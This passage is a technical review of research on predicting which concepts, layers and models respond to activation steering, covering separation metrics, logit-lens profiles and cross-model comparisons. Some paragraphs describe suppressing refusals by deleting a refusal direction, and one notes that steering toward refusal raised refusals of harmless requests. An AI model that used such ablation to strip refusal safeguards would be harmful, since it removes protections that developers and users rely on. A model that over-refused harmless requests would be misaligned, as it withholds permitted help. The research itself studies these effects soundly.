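For example, suppose two pairs in two dimensions have positives (3, 3) and (1, −3), with negatives (−1, 0) and (−3, 0) respectively. The differences are (4, 3) and (4, −3), so $v$ is (4, 0). Each difference has length 5 and a cosine of 4/5 with $v$, so the directional agreement is 0.8. Along $v$, the class means are 4 apart and each class has variance 1, so $d'$ is 4. The total variance is 11, so $S$ is 16/11, or about 1.5. If the positives' second coordinates were 10 and −10 instead, nothing would change along $v$ and $d'$ would still be 4, but directional agreement would fall to 0.37 and $S$ to 0.16.

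If the two members of each pair vary independently, directional agreement $\bar c$ is roughly $\sqrt{S/(1+S)}$, so it ranks concepts in almost the same order as $S$. The rankings can differ when the members of a pair vary together, because shared variation cancels in $\Delta_i$ but still affects $S$.

Small samples bias the other two measures upward, as they do $S$. If the classes did not differ and the noise were equal in all $D$ dimensions, $d'$ would be about $\sqrt{2D/n}$ with $n$ examples per class, which is 5.7 for 4,096 dimensions and 250 examples per class. The actual inflation is smaller because real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions. A developer can avoid it by holding back some examples for the measurement, but the studies that used these measures computed them on the training examples.

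### Thirty-six behaviours on one model

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) first reported that separation predicts steering. Braun's master's thesis, dated June 2025 and posted in February 2026, gives the full analysis. It uses 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred next week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs, using activations at the answer letter in layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun then added the vector on 500 new prompts and measured the change in the gap between the two answers' scores.

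Steering moved the gap the wrong way on about a third of the prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, so for the worst behaviours steering was as likely to move the gap the wrong way as the right way. On the six most steerable datasets, the gap shifted by an average of 2.1 to 3.2 points, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts, and it moved the wrong way on 10% to 23% of prompts.

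Both $d'$ and directional agreement correlated significantly with the average effect, the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and steerability. Braun measures steerability by adding $\alpha v$ for seven values of $\alpha$ between −1.5 and 1.5 and taking the slope of a line fitted to the average answer gap. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Because the lengths vary little within a dataset, these ratios imply a directional agreement of about 0.5 in the first group and under 0.25 in the second. The differences in the second group largely cancel in the average because their directions vary so much. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples, which is consistent with the sampling argument in the previous section.

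Braun repeated the $d'$ analysis along Fisher's direction and along the weights of a logistic regression. Even for the least steerable behaviours, the activations separated without overlap along Fisher's direction. This separation means little, as Cover's count implies, because Braun computed the direction from the same 1,000 activations. The $d'$ values along Fisher's direction did not correlate significantly with those along the mean difference.

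These are correlations, and Braun suggests that separation and steerability may both result from a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. One experiment in the thesis comes close to testing causation. Braun wrote the training prompts in seven ways, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with five worked examples. The instructions made the individual differences agree much more closely. Without an answer letter in the prompt, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. But no format steered clearly better than the others, and in every format between 29% and 43% of prompts moved the wrong way.

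This is probably because the same instruction appears in every positive example, which adds the same shift to every difference and raises agreement whether or not the shift has anything to do with the behaviour. The comparison may have favoured vectors built from the plain format, because all the test prompts used it. Still, a developer should compare directional agreement only between datasets that use the same prompt format.

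The prompt format had less effect on which behaviours steered well. Vectors built from different formats for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but for many pairs of formats, the steering results correlated above 0.8 across datasets. Rewriting the training prompts is therefore unlikely to make a behaviour that steers badly steer well.

### Six models and 38 datasets

In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether the relationship holds on newer models. They used 26 datasets on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety knowledge. At each layer, they built vectors from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half as a slope like Braun's.

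They also tried two more elaborate geometric measures. Manifold capacity depends on how few random dimensions the two classes can be projected onto and still be linearly separable. Intrinsic dimension estimates the number of independent directions in which the pair differences vary. The table gives Spearman correlations with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer. The fifth column of figures controls for the dataset, and the last shows where each model steered best on average.

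| Model | $S$ | Directional agreement | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension | $S$, controlling for dataset | Most steerable layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | −0.08 | 0.43 | 25 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 34 of 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 18 of 34 |
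| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 13 of 32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 12 of 28 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call $S$ the best predictor. Its Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, ranges from 0.69 to 0.82 across the six models and is the highest of any metric on five of them. Directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation than $S$ on every model, but the gaps are small enough to ignore. Manifold capacity takes more computation and predicts less well. Intrinsic dimension is close to useless. Its rank correlation was positive on the truthfulness and safety datasets and mostly negative on the personality ones.

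To control for layer, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both $S$ and steerability and correlated what remained. The rank correlation across all the models was 0.72, so $S$ helps to choose between concepts at a given layer. When they subtracted each dataset's average instead, the correlation was 0.56, so $S$ is a weaker guide to the best layer for a given concept.

The confidence intervals, such as 0.57 to 0.66 for $S$ on Llama 3.1 8B, are probably too narrow. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the roughly 1,200 combinations on that model carry much less information than 1,200 independent cases would. For judging new concepts, the effective sample size is closer to 38.

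The way these studies score steering may also inflate the correlations. The slope measures the change per unit of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ multiplies $v$, so a concept with a longer $v$ is steered more strongly at the same $\alpha$. The squared length of $v$ is also the numerator of $S$. On the personality datasets, this numerator alone had a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.74 with steerability. Dividing by the variance raised the correlation on five of the six models and made no difference on Qwen3-4B, so $S$ adds information beyond length. A comparison with all vectors scaled to the same length would show how much.

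To find out why $S$ predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction $v_0$:

$$x = \alpha_0 v_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i v_i$$

The coefficient $\alpha_0$ was higher on average in the positive class. The other coefficients were noise, and all but a few were zero. Over 6,000 runs, $S$ had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated direction and $v_0$. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active noise features and about zero with the overlap between features.

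The researchers take this as evidence that $S$ predicts steering because it shows how well a developer has recovered the true direction. The formula in the previous section already implies this result, since for a fixed number of examples a higher $S$ means a smaller angular error. The artificial classes differed only along $v_0$, so the result doesn't cover data with confounds.

### Decoding the answer early

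Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile (April 2026) starts from the model's output instead of from the separation between classes. Its main component is the share of prompts on which the correct next token already ranks first at layer $\ell$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_t\, C\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)_t = t_i\right]$$

As before, $C$ is the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, and $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$. Researchers call this early decoding the logit lens. The second component is the probe gap, $A_{\text{mlp}} - A_{\text{lin}}$, where $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is the accuracy after the small corrective network from the previous section adjusts the activation. The third, perturbation sensitivity, measures how much a small random perturbation at one layer changes the final scores.

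The probe gap varies widely across tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens got at most 28% of geography answers right at any layer, while the network got all of them right, a gap of 0.72. The gap for arithmetic was 0.22. For opposites and analogies, the accuracy of both rose at about the same depth, but for sequences the network succeeded many layers earlier than the logit lens.

These measurements define the three regimes of the previous section. Billa thinks more elaborate methods might work where a concept is present but not decodable, but the experiments tested only difference-of-means steering, so this prediction has not been tested.

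Billa built 25 matched families to obtain the correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, though the steering analysis could use only 24 of them. Each family had two single-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", with about 22 items per answer. The correlation of 0.18 for mixed formats came from so few families that a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But a developer's real candidates are more likely to resemble the mixed set, and the result for matched families gives little indication of how well the ranking would work on that set.

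Billa also proposes that difference-of-means steering won't work if $A_{\text{lin}}$ stays below 0.05 at every layer, and probably will if it's above 0.1. The first part of this rule fits the data from Gemma-2-2B well. In the eight families below 0.05 with a steering result, steering at the best layer raised the target's probability by at most 0.008. The second part fits less well, because the twelve families that passed 0.1 had gains from 0.006 to 0.198, and only five gains were above 0.1. One of those five is for the gender family, whose gain of 0.012 looked puzzling earlier. Billa's table of all the families lists the gain as 0.151, so the family may not be an exception.

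The predictor improved with model size. Across five Pythia models, which are open models trained alike at different sizes, the correlation rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at 2.8 billion and stayed there at 6.9 billion. The number of families above 0.1 rose from five to nine out of 23. Steering itself showed a less clear trend, with an average gain of 0.011 on the smallest model, 0.038 on the second smallest and 0.037 on the largest.

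Rankings also transferred from Qwen-1.5B to larger models, as they had from Gemma-2-2B to Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on Qwen-1.5B correlated with gains on Llama-3.1-8B at 0.85 and on Qwen-7B at 0.88, predicting them about as well as the larger models' own scores did. A developer could therefore screen a long list of concepts on a small model, at least if the concepts have single-token answers and share a format.

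### Choosing the layer

Within a single concept family, $A_{\text{lin}}$ correlated with the steering effect across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.87. But both tend to increase with depth. When Billa controlled for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant.

The next table shows how much probability the target gained when Billa chose the layer in different ways. The second column uses the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$, excluding the last layer, where the logit lens behaves oddly.

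| Family | Best layer by exhaustive search | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Trained probes are a poor guide to which layer to steer. They are accurate at every layer, and the differences in their accuracy have little to do with steering. For sequences, the most accurate probe was at a layer where steering had almost no effect. Choosing the layer by $A_{\text{lin}}$ works much better, but so does always steering at the second-to-last layer, which gets at least 92% of the best gain on four families and 79% on geography. On this model, most of the benefit comes from steering late. Excluding the last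 layer also matters, because choosing by $A_{\text{lin}}$ would otherwise select it for geography and get 0.1% of the best gain.

Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before decoding. It is better at showing when a concept first appears but worse at choosing layers. For arithmetic, steering at the layer it chose slightly lowered the target's probability. This makes sense because the model applies no such correction to the steering vector.

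$A_{\text{lin}}$ needs a known correct answer that fits in one token, so it can't be used for behaviours like sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). In *Predictable Steering* (ICML 2026 workshop), Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues instead chose the layer with the highest $d'$, which needs only contrasting examples. This worked well for five behaviours on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the best improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ took 15 runs and recovered 97%. Choosing the layer by $d'$ was least reliable for hallucination. On Llama, the layer with the highest $d'$ raised the share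 of matching answers from 36% to 48%, while the best layer raised it to 80%.

Each test set had 50 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about six points, and many of the smaller gaps between layers may be noise. The researchers also didn't compare choosing a layer by $d'$ with using a fixed layer. On Llama and Qwen, the best layers were between 11 and 18 for all but one combination of model and behaviour, so a fixed layer in that range might have done nearly as well.

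Hundia and colleagues then repeated the test on free text and had another language model grade the responses for behaviour and fluency. The results depended on which activations they used to build the vector. When they averaged activations over all the tokens of a response, the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 89% of the best improvement and the top three recovered 100%. When they used only the last token, the figures were 33% and 90%.

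A third version used the last token before the response began, under system prompts that told the model to show the behaviour or its opposite. This gave the highest $d'$ values, with maxima between 16 and 29, compared with at most 7 for the averaged responses. Yet it was less reliable than averaging for choosing layers (80% and 99%). The two classes differ in the wording of their system prompts, which probably inflates $d'$ just as Braun's instructions inflated directional agreement. A high $d'$ for one way of building vectors is therefore no evidence that it works better than another.

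The studies differ on which layers are good for steering. For Billa's factual concepts, steering worked in the last quarter of the model but had no effect in the middle. Bhattarai and Alhanai found the most steerable layer near the middle on three models, somewhat later on Qwen3-14B, and close to the end on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B. Hundia and colleagues mostly found good layers near the middle, but on Gemma-2-9B they stopped at layer 31 of 42, so they did not test that model's last quarter.

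In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against steering at very late layers. They amplified refusal-related features from sparse autoencoders and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, only 3% of features failed to produce that increase at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Activation vectors often have larger norms in later layers, so the same strength may have been a smaller relative change at layer 36.

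Khan and colleagues used the crowding of a feature's neighbourhood as their predictor, measured by the feature's average cosine similarity with the 50 features most similar to it. Features in more crowded neighbourhoods needed less steering strength, with a correlation of −0.55 at layer 20 and −0.33 at layer 36. The relationship was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest correlation for a similar measure was −0.27. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry predicted only whether a feature worked at all. Their keyword-based detection caught only 57.5% of refusals, which may have weakened the correlations.

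Part of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of outcome being steered. A difference of means for "Paris" has to align with the word "Paris" in the output, which happens in late layers. For a preference between two options, later layers still have to turn the preference into the letter A or B, so steering near the end may come too late. Billa's own test on refusal fits this account. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a direction at the middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.8% accuracy, and steering was already effective there. But on two-choice questions, steering worked best near the end in Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, so the best layer also depends on the model, and neither "middle" nor "late" is a safe default.

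### Judging single responses

A developer may want to know whether a steering vector worked on a particular prompt, even when it works on average. Braun suggested that $\kappa$, the position along the steering direction, might show this. Hundia and colleagues tested this by letting the steered model answer, running the question and answer through the model again without steering, and checking whether $\kappa$ was positive. They measured how well a positive $\kappa$ matched successful steering with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

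On two-choice questions, three behaviours scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on all three models. The other two, survival instinct and sycophancy, scored between −0.07 and 0.30. Maximum $d'$ was about 5 to 10 in the first group and 1.7 to 2.5 in the second, which suggests that a developer can use $d'$ to judge when to trust $\kappa$. The cutoff can't be determined from these data, because there are only five behaviours and none falls in the gap between the groups.

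This method checks a finished answer, so it doesn't forecast whether steering will work. On two-choice questions the check is fairly easy, because the chosen letter is already in the text and $\kappa$ only has to show whether that letter matches the behaviour. In free text, the scores varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. A developer who steers free text still needs a human or a language model to read the responses.

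## Comparisons between models

A developer who wants to reuse a steering recipe needs to know how much its results vary between models. Studies that rank concepts within a model can't show this. Researchers first studied this by applying the same recipe to two models and checking whether the same behaviours responded.

### One recipe on many models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions, on traits such as wanting power or believing in utilitarianism. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data. Behaviours that steered well on one model usually steered well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when instructions in the prompt made the test conditions differ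 from those used to build the vector. The researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A smaller test that added Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B gave high correlations for every pair of models.

Reliability carried over less well. Tan and colleagues also measured how much the steering effect varied from question to question within each dataset, and this variation correlated at only 0.47 between the two models. Some of it came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer that showed the behaviour was labelled A or B. A good average effect on one model is therefore weak evidence about how many prompts will show the opposite of the intended effect on another.

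Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models, with less encouraging results. Both kinds of vector replace worked examples of a task. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens), while a task vector is a copy of the whole activation at one layer. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples.

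| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, after search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The search covered every layer, eight strengths and between 2 and 1,024 attention heads. The researchers took the best score over all settings on the same test items, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations never reached half the five-example accuracy.

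Function vectors depend on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. On GPT-J, an older model, about ten heads were enough. On Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, improved function vectors on average but worsened task vectors, a closely related method.

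A method can also look good because its inventors tested it on a favourable model. The original DoLa results covered only the Llama 1 family. DoLa raised one published score for Llama 1 7B from 41% to 64%, but Da Silva and colleagues found that the original calculation had skipped a normalisation step. The corrected score was 52%. Most other models gained little or nothing from DoLa.

In earlier chat models, researchers had found that removing a single direction reliably suppressed refusals, with little effect on other abilities. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the same kind of intervention was less reliable and did more damage to general ability in four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They compared their results with earlier published ones rather than running a controlled experiment, but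 they offer a plausible reason for the difference. Whether a chat model refuses is determined before its first word, while in reasoning models the outcome depends partly on what the model writes in its chain of thought.

### Does the concept or the model matter more?

The results from Tan's group and Da Silva's look contradictory, but a correlation between models captures only part of the variation. Suppose the effect of steering concept $c$ on model $m$ is

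$$y_{cm} = \mu + a_c + b_m + e_{cm}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_c$ is how easy the concept is in general, $b_m$ is how responsive the model is in general, and $e_{cm}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pair, including measurement noise. If the $e_{cm}$ are independent and equally variable in both models, the correlation between two models across concepts is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{var}(a)}{\operatorname{var}(a)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

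The rank correlation of 0.77 does not depend on the model term $b_m$, so it does not measure whether one model is much harder to steer overall. If every behaviour responded exactly two points less on Qwen than on Llama, the correlation would still be perfect. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, about 77% of the variation between behaviours within a model is common to both models.

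The data from Fan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of all three terms. They sorted their 150 concepts into three groups. Low-level concepts concern surface form (such as using emojis), mid-level ones concern conversational moves (such as asking a clarifying question), and high-level ones concern persona or topic. They built vectors in two ways, as a difference of means and from the weights of a trained probe. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

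| Model | Difference of means: low, mid, high | Probe weights: low, mid, high |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3, 24.1, 23.1 | 6.9, 13.2, 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2, 29.7, 27.0 | 14.7, 29.8, 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2, 20.6, 19.5 | 10.4, 24.5, 21.8 |

For difference-of-means vectors, the type of concept accounts for about 83% of the variance among the nine rates and the model for about 15%. For probe weights, concept type accounts for about 46% and the model for about 49%. The better method also depends on the model, since difference of means performed clearly better on Qwen and probe weights performed slightly better on the other two.

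These shares are crude. Each rate averages 50 concepts, which hides most of the variation between them, and all three models are small. The rates also average over every strength tried, so a model with a narrow useful range scores low even if some strength works well. This range varies a lot between models. With probe weights, Llama needed less than a twentieth of the strength that the other two models did.

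Some of the apparent difference between models therefore comes from settings that a developer can tune. In a cross-family comparison, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered models from English to Chinese and back. For every model, some combination of layer and strength gave complete control in both directions, but the best layers differed considerably between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) likewise had to choose the layer and strength separately for each of three models. With those settings, steering toward refusal had a similar effect on all three, and refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones.

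*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed settings also make concepts look more different than they are, because a concept that fails at one layer may steer well at another. Robertson's group ranked layers by a form of directional agreement, measured at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 highest-ranked layers cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by about 40%, averaged over three model families. Tan and colleagues had checked for this problem by repeating the layer search on their worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for nearly all of them. Both findings may hold, since Tan's group scored two-choice answers and Robertson's scored free text.

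Tuning doesn't remove all the variation. In Robertson and colleagues' data, concepts whose direction changed more from question to question tended to have lower best scores even after the search ($r = -0.46$). After the search by Da Silva's group, nearly half of the model-task combinations were still below 90%.

For difference-of-means steering, I would expect the concept to matter more than the model once the settings are tuned.

 

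Bhattarai and Alhanai provide indirect evidence that models do not differ greatly in overall responsiveness to steering in ways that their signal-to-noise ratio $S$ fails to track. When they pooled six models, $S$ had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability, within the range for single models. Large untracked differences would have lowered the pooled correlation. In contrast, the evidence on function vectors and task vectors suggests that whether the method works at all can depend on the model.

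### When steerability appears during training

Two models with the same architecture and data can still differ if one has trained for longer. In *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this using checkpoints taken every 15,000 steps from a single training run of Crystal, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue so that it could follow instructions. They then estimated directions for six emotions from pairs of short scenarios, added them to the checkpoint's activations, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output.

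Steering toward anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could write angry text on request well before steering could produce it, so a model's ability to express a concept doesn't show that a steering vector for it will work.

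She and colleagues also found that the activations aligned more strongly with the estimated directions as training went on. For anger, the alignment looked like noise before 48% of training and was strong in the higher layers after 68%. Similarly, steering toward correct answers on multiple-choice tests lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones.

The exact timing of the onset is uncertain. ChatGPT rated outputs on a scale whose top was the steered output of the finished chat model, and the researchers used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. If activations changed in size during training, the steering's strength relative to them would have changed too, which could explain part of the sudden onset. The study covered only two models, and the most effective strength was about 10 for Crystal and 3 for Amber.

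Differences in training could explain some of the variation that Da Silva's group could not trace to architecture. They suspected the amount and quality of training data but had too few public checkpoints to test this properly. Concepts became steerable at different stages of training, so training could affect both how well a model responds to steering in general and which concepts steer best. A developer who screens concepts on an unfinished model may therefore reject some that would steer well later.

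### A predictor that ranks models

For steering, the main study to use models as its cases is by Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*. The predictor needs a set of labelled sentences and a model that turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding. Let $D_X$ hold the cosine distance between every pair of embeddings, and let $D_y$ hold 0 for pairs with the same label and a fixed positive number for pairs with different labels. The predictor is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

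$$\text{stability}(X, y) = \rho\big(\operatorname{vec}(D_X),\, \operatorname{vec}(D_y)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{vec}$ lists each pair once. Raju calls this supervised geometric stability.

Since $D_y$ takes only two values, the score is a rescaled AUROC. Let $A$ be the chance that a random pair with different labels is farther apart than a random pair with the same label. For two classes of equal size and many sentences, the score is about $0.87\,(2A-1)$. The score therefore measures how well the labels match the distances, much like other measures of separation.

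Raju computed the score on one set of 400 or 500 sentences and tested steering on a separate set, so that chance features of one sample could not inflate both the score and the steering result. To test steering, Raju trained a logistic regression classifier on half of the second set and added its weight vector to the embeddings of the other half at strengths from −2 to 2. Raju recorded the largest drop in the classifier's accuracy, repeated the test with 15 random seeds, and averaged the results for each model.

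The first experiment used 69 embedding models and artificial sentences about sentiment. The other two used 35 models each. The task in SST-2 is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and the task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The table gives rank correlations with the drop in accuracy.

| Predictor | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
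|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Silhouette score | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Label-free stability | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Supervised stability, controlling for Fisher and silhouette | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

In the artificial data, the same sentence could appear in both sets because Raju drew 1,000 sentences from only 512 distinct ones. SST-2 and MNLI don't have this problem, and the correlations there are even higher.

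The label-free version splits the embedding's dimensions at random into two halves, computes all the distances from each half, and correlates the two lists. This tests whether the geometry is consistent, without reference to any task. Sentiment is one of the main things that varies in the artificial sentences, so a consistent geometry tends to reflect sentiment. Real sentences vary in many other ways, and the label-free score was nearly useless on them. A developer therefore can't use this measure to rate a model as steerable in general, and needs labelled examples of the particular concept.

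The Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of separation, did nearly as well as supervised stability. Raju takes the partial correlations in the last row as evidence that stability reflects not just separation but also how well the class structure withstands perturbation. But the supervised formula doesn't perturb anything, and several noisy measures of one quantity would also produce sizeable partial correlations. If steering success depended only on separation, and stability, Fisher and silhouette each tracked separation with independent errors, the raw correlations in the table would imply partial correlations of about 0.57, 0.78 and 0.79, not far from what Raju found.

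The main weakness is the definition of steering success. A sentence-embedding model doesn't write text, so Raju could only measure a change in a classifier's decisions. For the two-class tasks, the classifier computes $w^\top x + b$ and checks whether the result is positive. Adding $\alpha w/\lVert w\rVert$ to every embedding gives

$$w^\top\left(x + \alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) + b = w^\top x + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

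This has the same effect as moving the classifier's threshold. With a large enough shift, the classifier gives every sentence the same label, and its accuracy on balanced data falls to 50%. A classifier that starts at 95% can lose 45 points, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 20. The outcome therefore partly measures separation itself, which makes the high correlations much less surprising. Raju's comparison doesn't include the classifier's accuracy before steering, which would have been a natural baseline.

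In a language model, later layers have to turn the altered activation into words, and steering fails at this step for many well-separated concepts. Raju's test does not include this step. Raju acknowledges the limitation and says the next test should use models that generate text.

There was also little steering to predict on MNLI. The classifier's direction lowered accuracy only 1.3 times as much as random directions, compared with 2.7 times on SST-2 and 10.8 times on the artificial sentences. The average stability score on MNLI was 0.02, meaning pairs with different labels were farther apart only about 51% of the time. The correlation of 0.97 shows that the score can rank models by very small differences, but these may not matter in practice. Average scores on the other two tasks were 0.23 and 0.60, so a cutoff chosen for one task would not work for another.

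Many of the models also belong to the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The most steerable models had mostly learned from labelled pairs of similar and dissimilar sentences, while the least steerable had trained without labels or for search. The predictor may partly be distinguishing between these types of training. Testing it on whole families that were held out would show how well it ranks models within a type.

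### Inferring from other models to a new one

A developer with one new model can use the ranking of concepts from other models, with some confidence, to choose which concepts to try first. Tan's correlation of 0.77 supports this, as does the transfer of Billa's rankings from small models to larger ones. Individual forecasts will still often be wrong. With a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of a linear forecast's errors is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the outcome being forecast, which is 64% at $r = 0.77$.

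The overall success rate is much harder to forecast. If the success rates of the three models Fan's group tested were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a fourth model would run from about 4% to 34% with difference-of-means vectors and from zero to almost 50% with probe weights. Looking only at models of similar size may not narrow these intervals much. The seven largest models in Da Silva's study all did reasonably well with task vectors, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which larger models were not necessarily more steerable.

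A perfect record on a few models is also weak evidence. If a method has worked on four models out of four, it could still fail on as many as 53% of models, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 36 successes out of 36, the limit would be 8%. Both figures assume that the tested models are independent and that the new model comes from the same population. Models from one family share much of their data and design, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. The new model may also differ in kind from those tested, as reasoning models did when researchers had studied refusal mainly in chat models.

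A few measurements on the new model would help more than additional measurements on other models. The developer could take several concepts with known results on other models, tune the layer and strength for them on the new model, and estimate $b_m$ from the average difference between the new results and the known ones. Adding that estimate to each remaining concept's average on other models gives a forecast. None of these studies tested this procedure, and it can't predict effects specific to one concept in one model. For example, one refusal direction worked on Llama-3 and backfired on Gemma-2. The statistics that predict steering's side effects also differ between models. To find such cases, the developer has to try the intervention on the new model.

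## Short trial interventions and forecasts of side effects

A developer can try an intervention on a new model without running a full evaluation, for example by deleting a direction while the model answers a few hundred prompts or by steering it for a few tokens. Such a trial takes more compute than reading activations, but it provides evidence about how the model uses them, which their geometry alone can't provide. Two networks can have identical activations on all of a developer's data and still use them differently. An intervention can reveal this difference because it gives the later layers an activation they would not otherwise have received, and the outcome depends on what those layers do with it.

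### Detecting, steering and silencing

A developer can use an estimated direction $d$, scaled to length 1, for three jobs. To detect a behaviour, the developer computes $d^\top h$ and compares it with a threshold. To steer, the developer adds $\alpha d$. To silence the behaviour, the developer deletes the activation's component along $d$:

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\,d$$

The independent researcher who compared refusal directions in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 argues that people usually test a direction $d$ by detection and steering, then assume that the model relies on it. Steering shows only that a large enough push along $d$ changes behaviour. This fits the finding in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors have the same effect. Silencing $d$ tests whether the model needs it, which the researcher calls a necessity check.

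A little geometry shows how steering can succeed where silencing fails. Suppose the model uses a direction $u$, and the estimate mixes it with a perpendicular confound $v$, so that $d = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v$. Steering moves the activation by $\alpha\cos\theta$ along $u$. If the cosine is 0.5, the developer can make up for the error by steering twice as hard. Silencing has no such remedy. An activation with components $a$ along $u$ and $b$ along $v$ ends up with

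$$a' = a\sin^2\theta - b\sin\theta\cos\theta$$

along $u$. With a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of $a$ survives. If $b$ is negative, the second term adds to what is left, and the behaviour may even become more common.

The researcher compared the difference of means with the weights of a logistic regression. The last column gives the cosine between the plain difference of means and a "whitened" version.

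| Model and behaviour | Deleting the difference of means | Deleting the regression direction | Plain–whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silences | Silences | 0.92 or above |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silences | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rise by 3 points | Silences | 0.54 |
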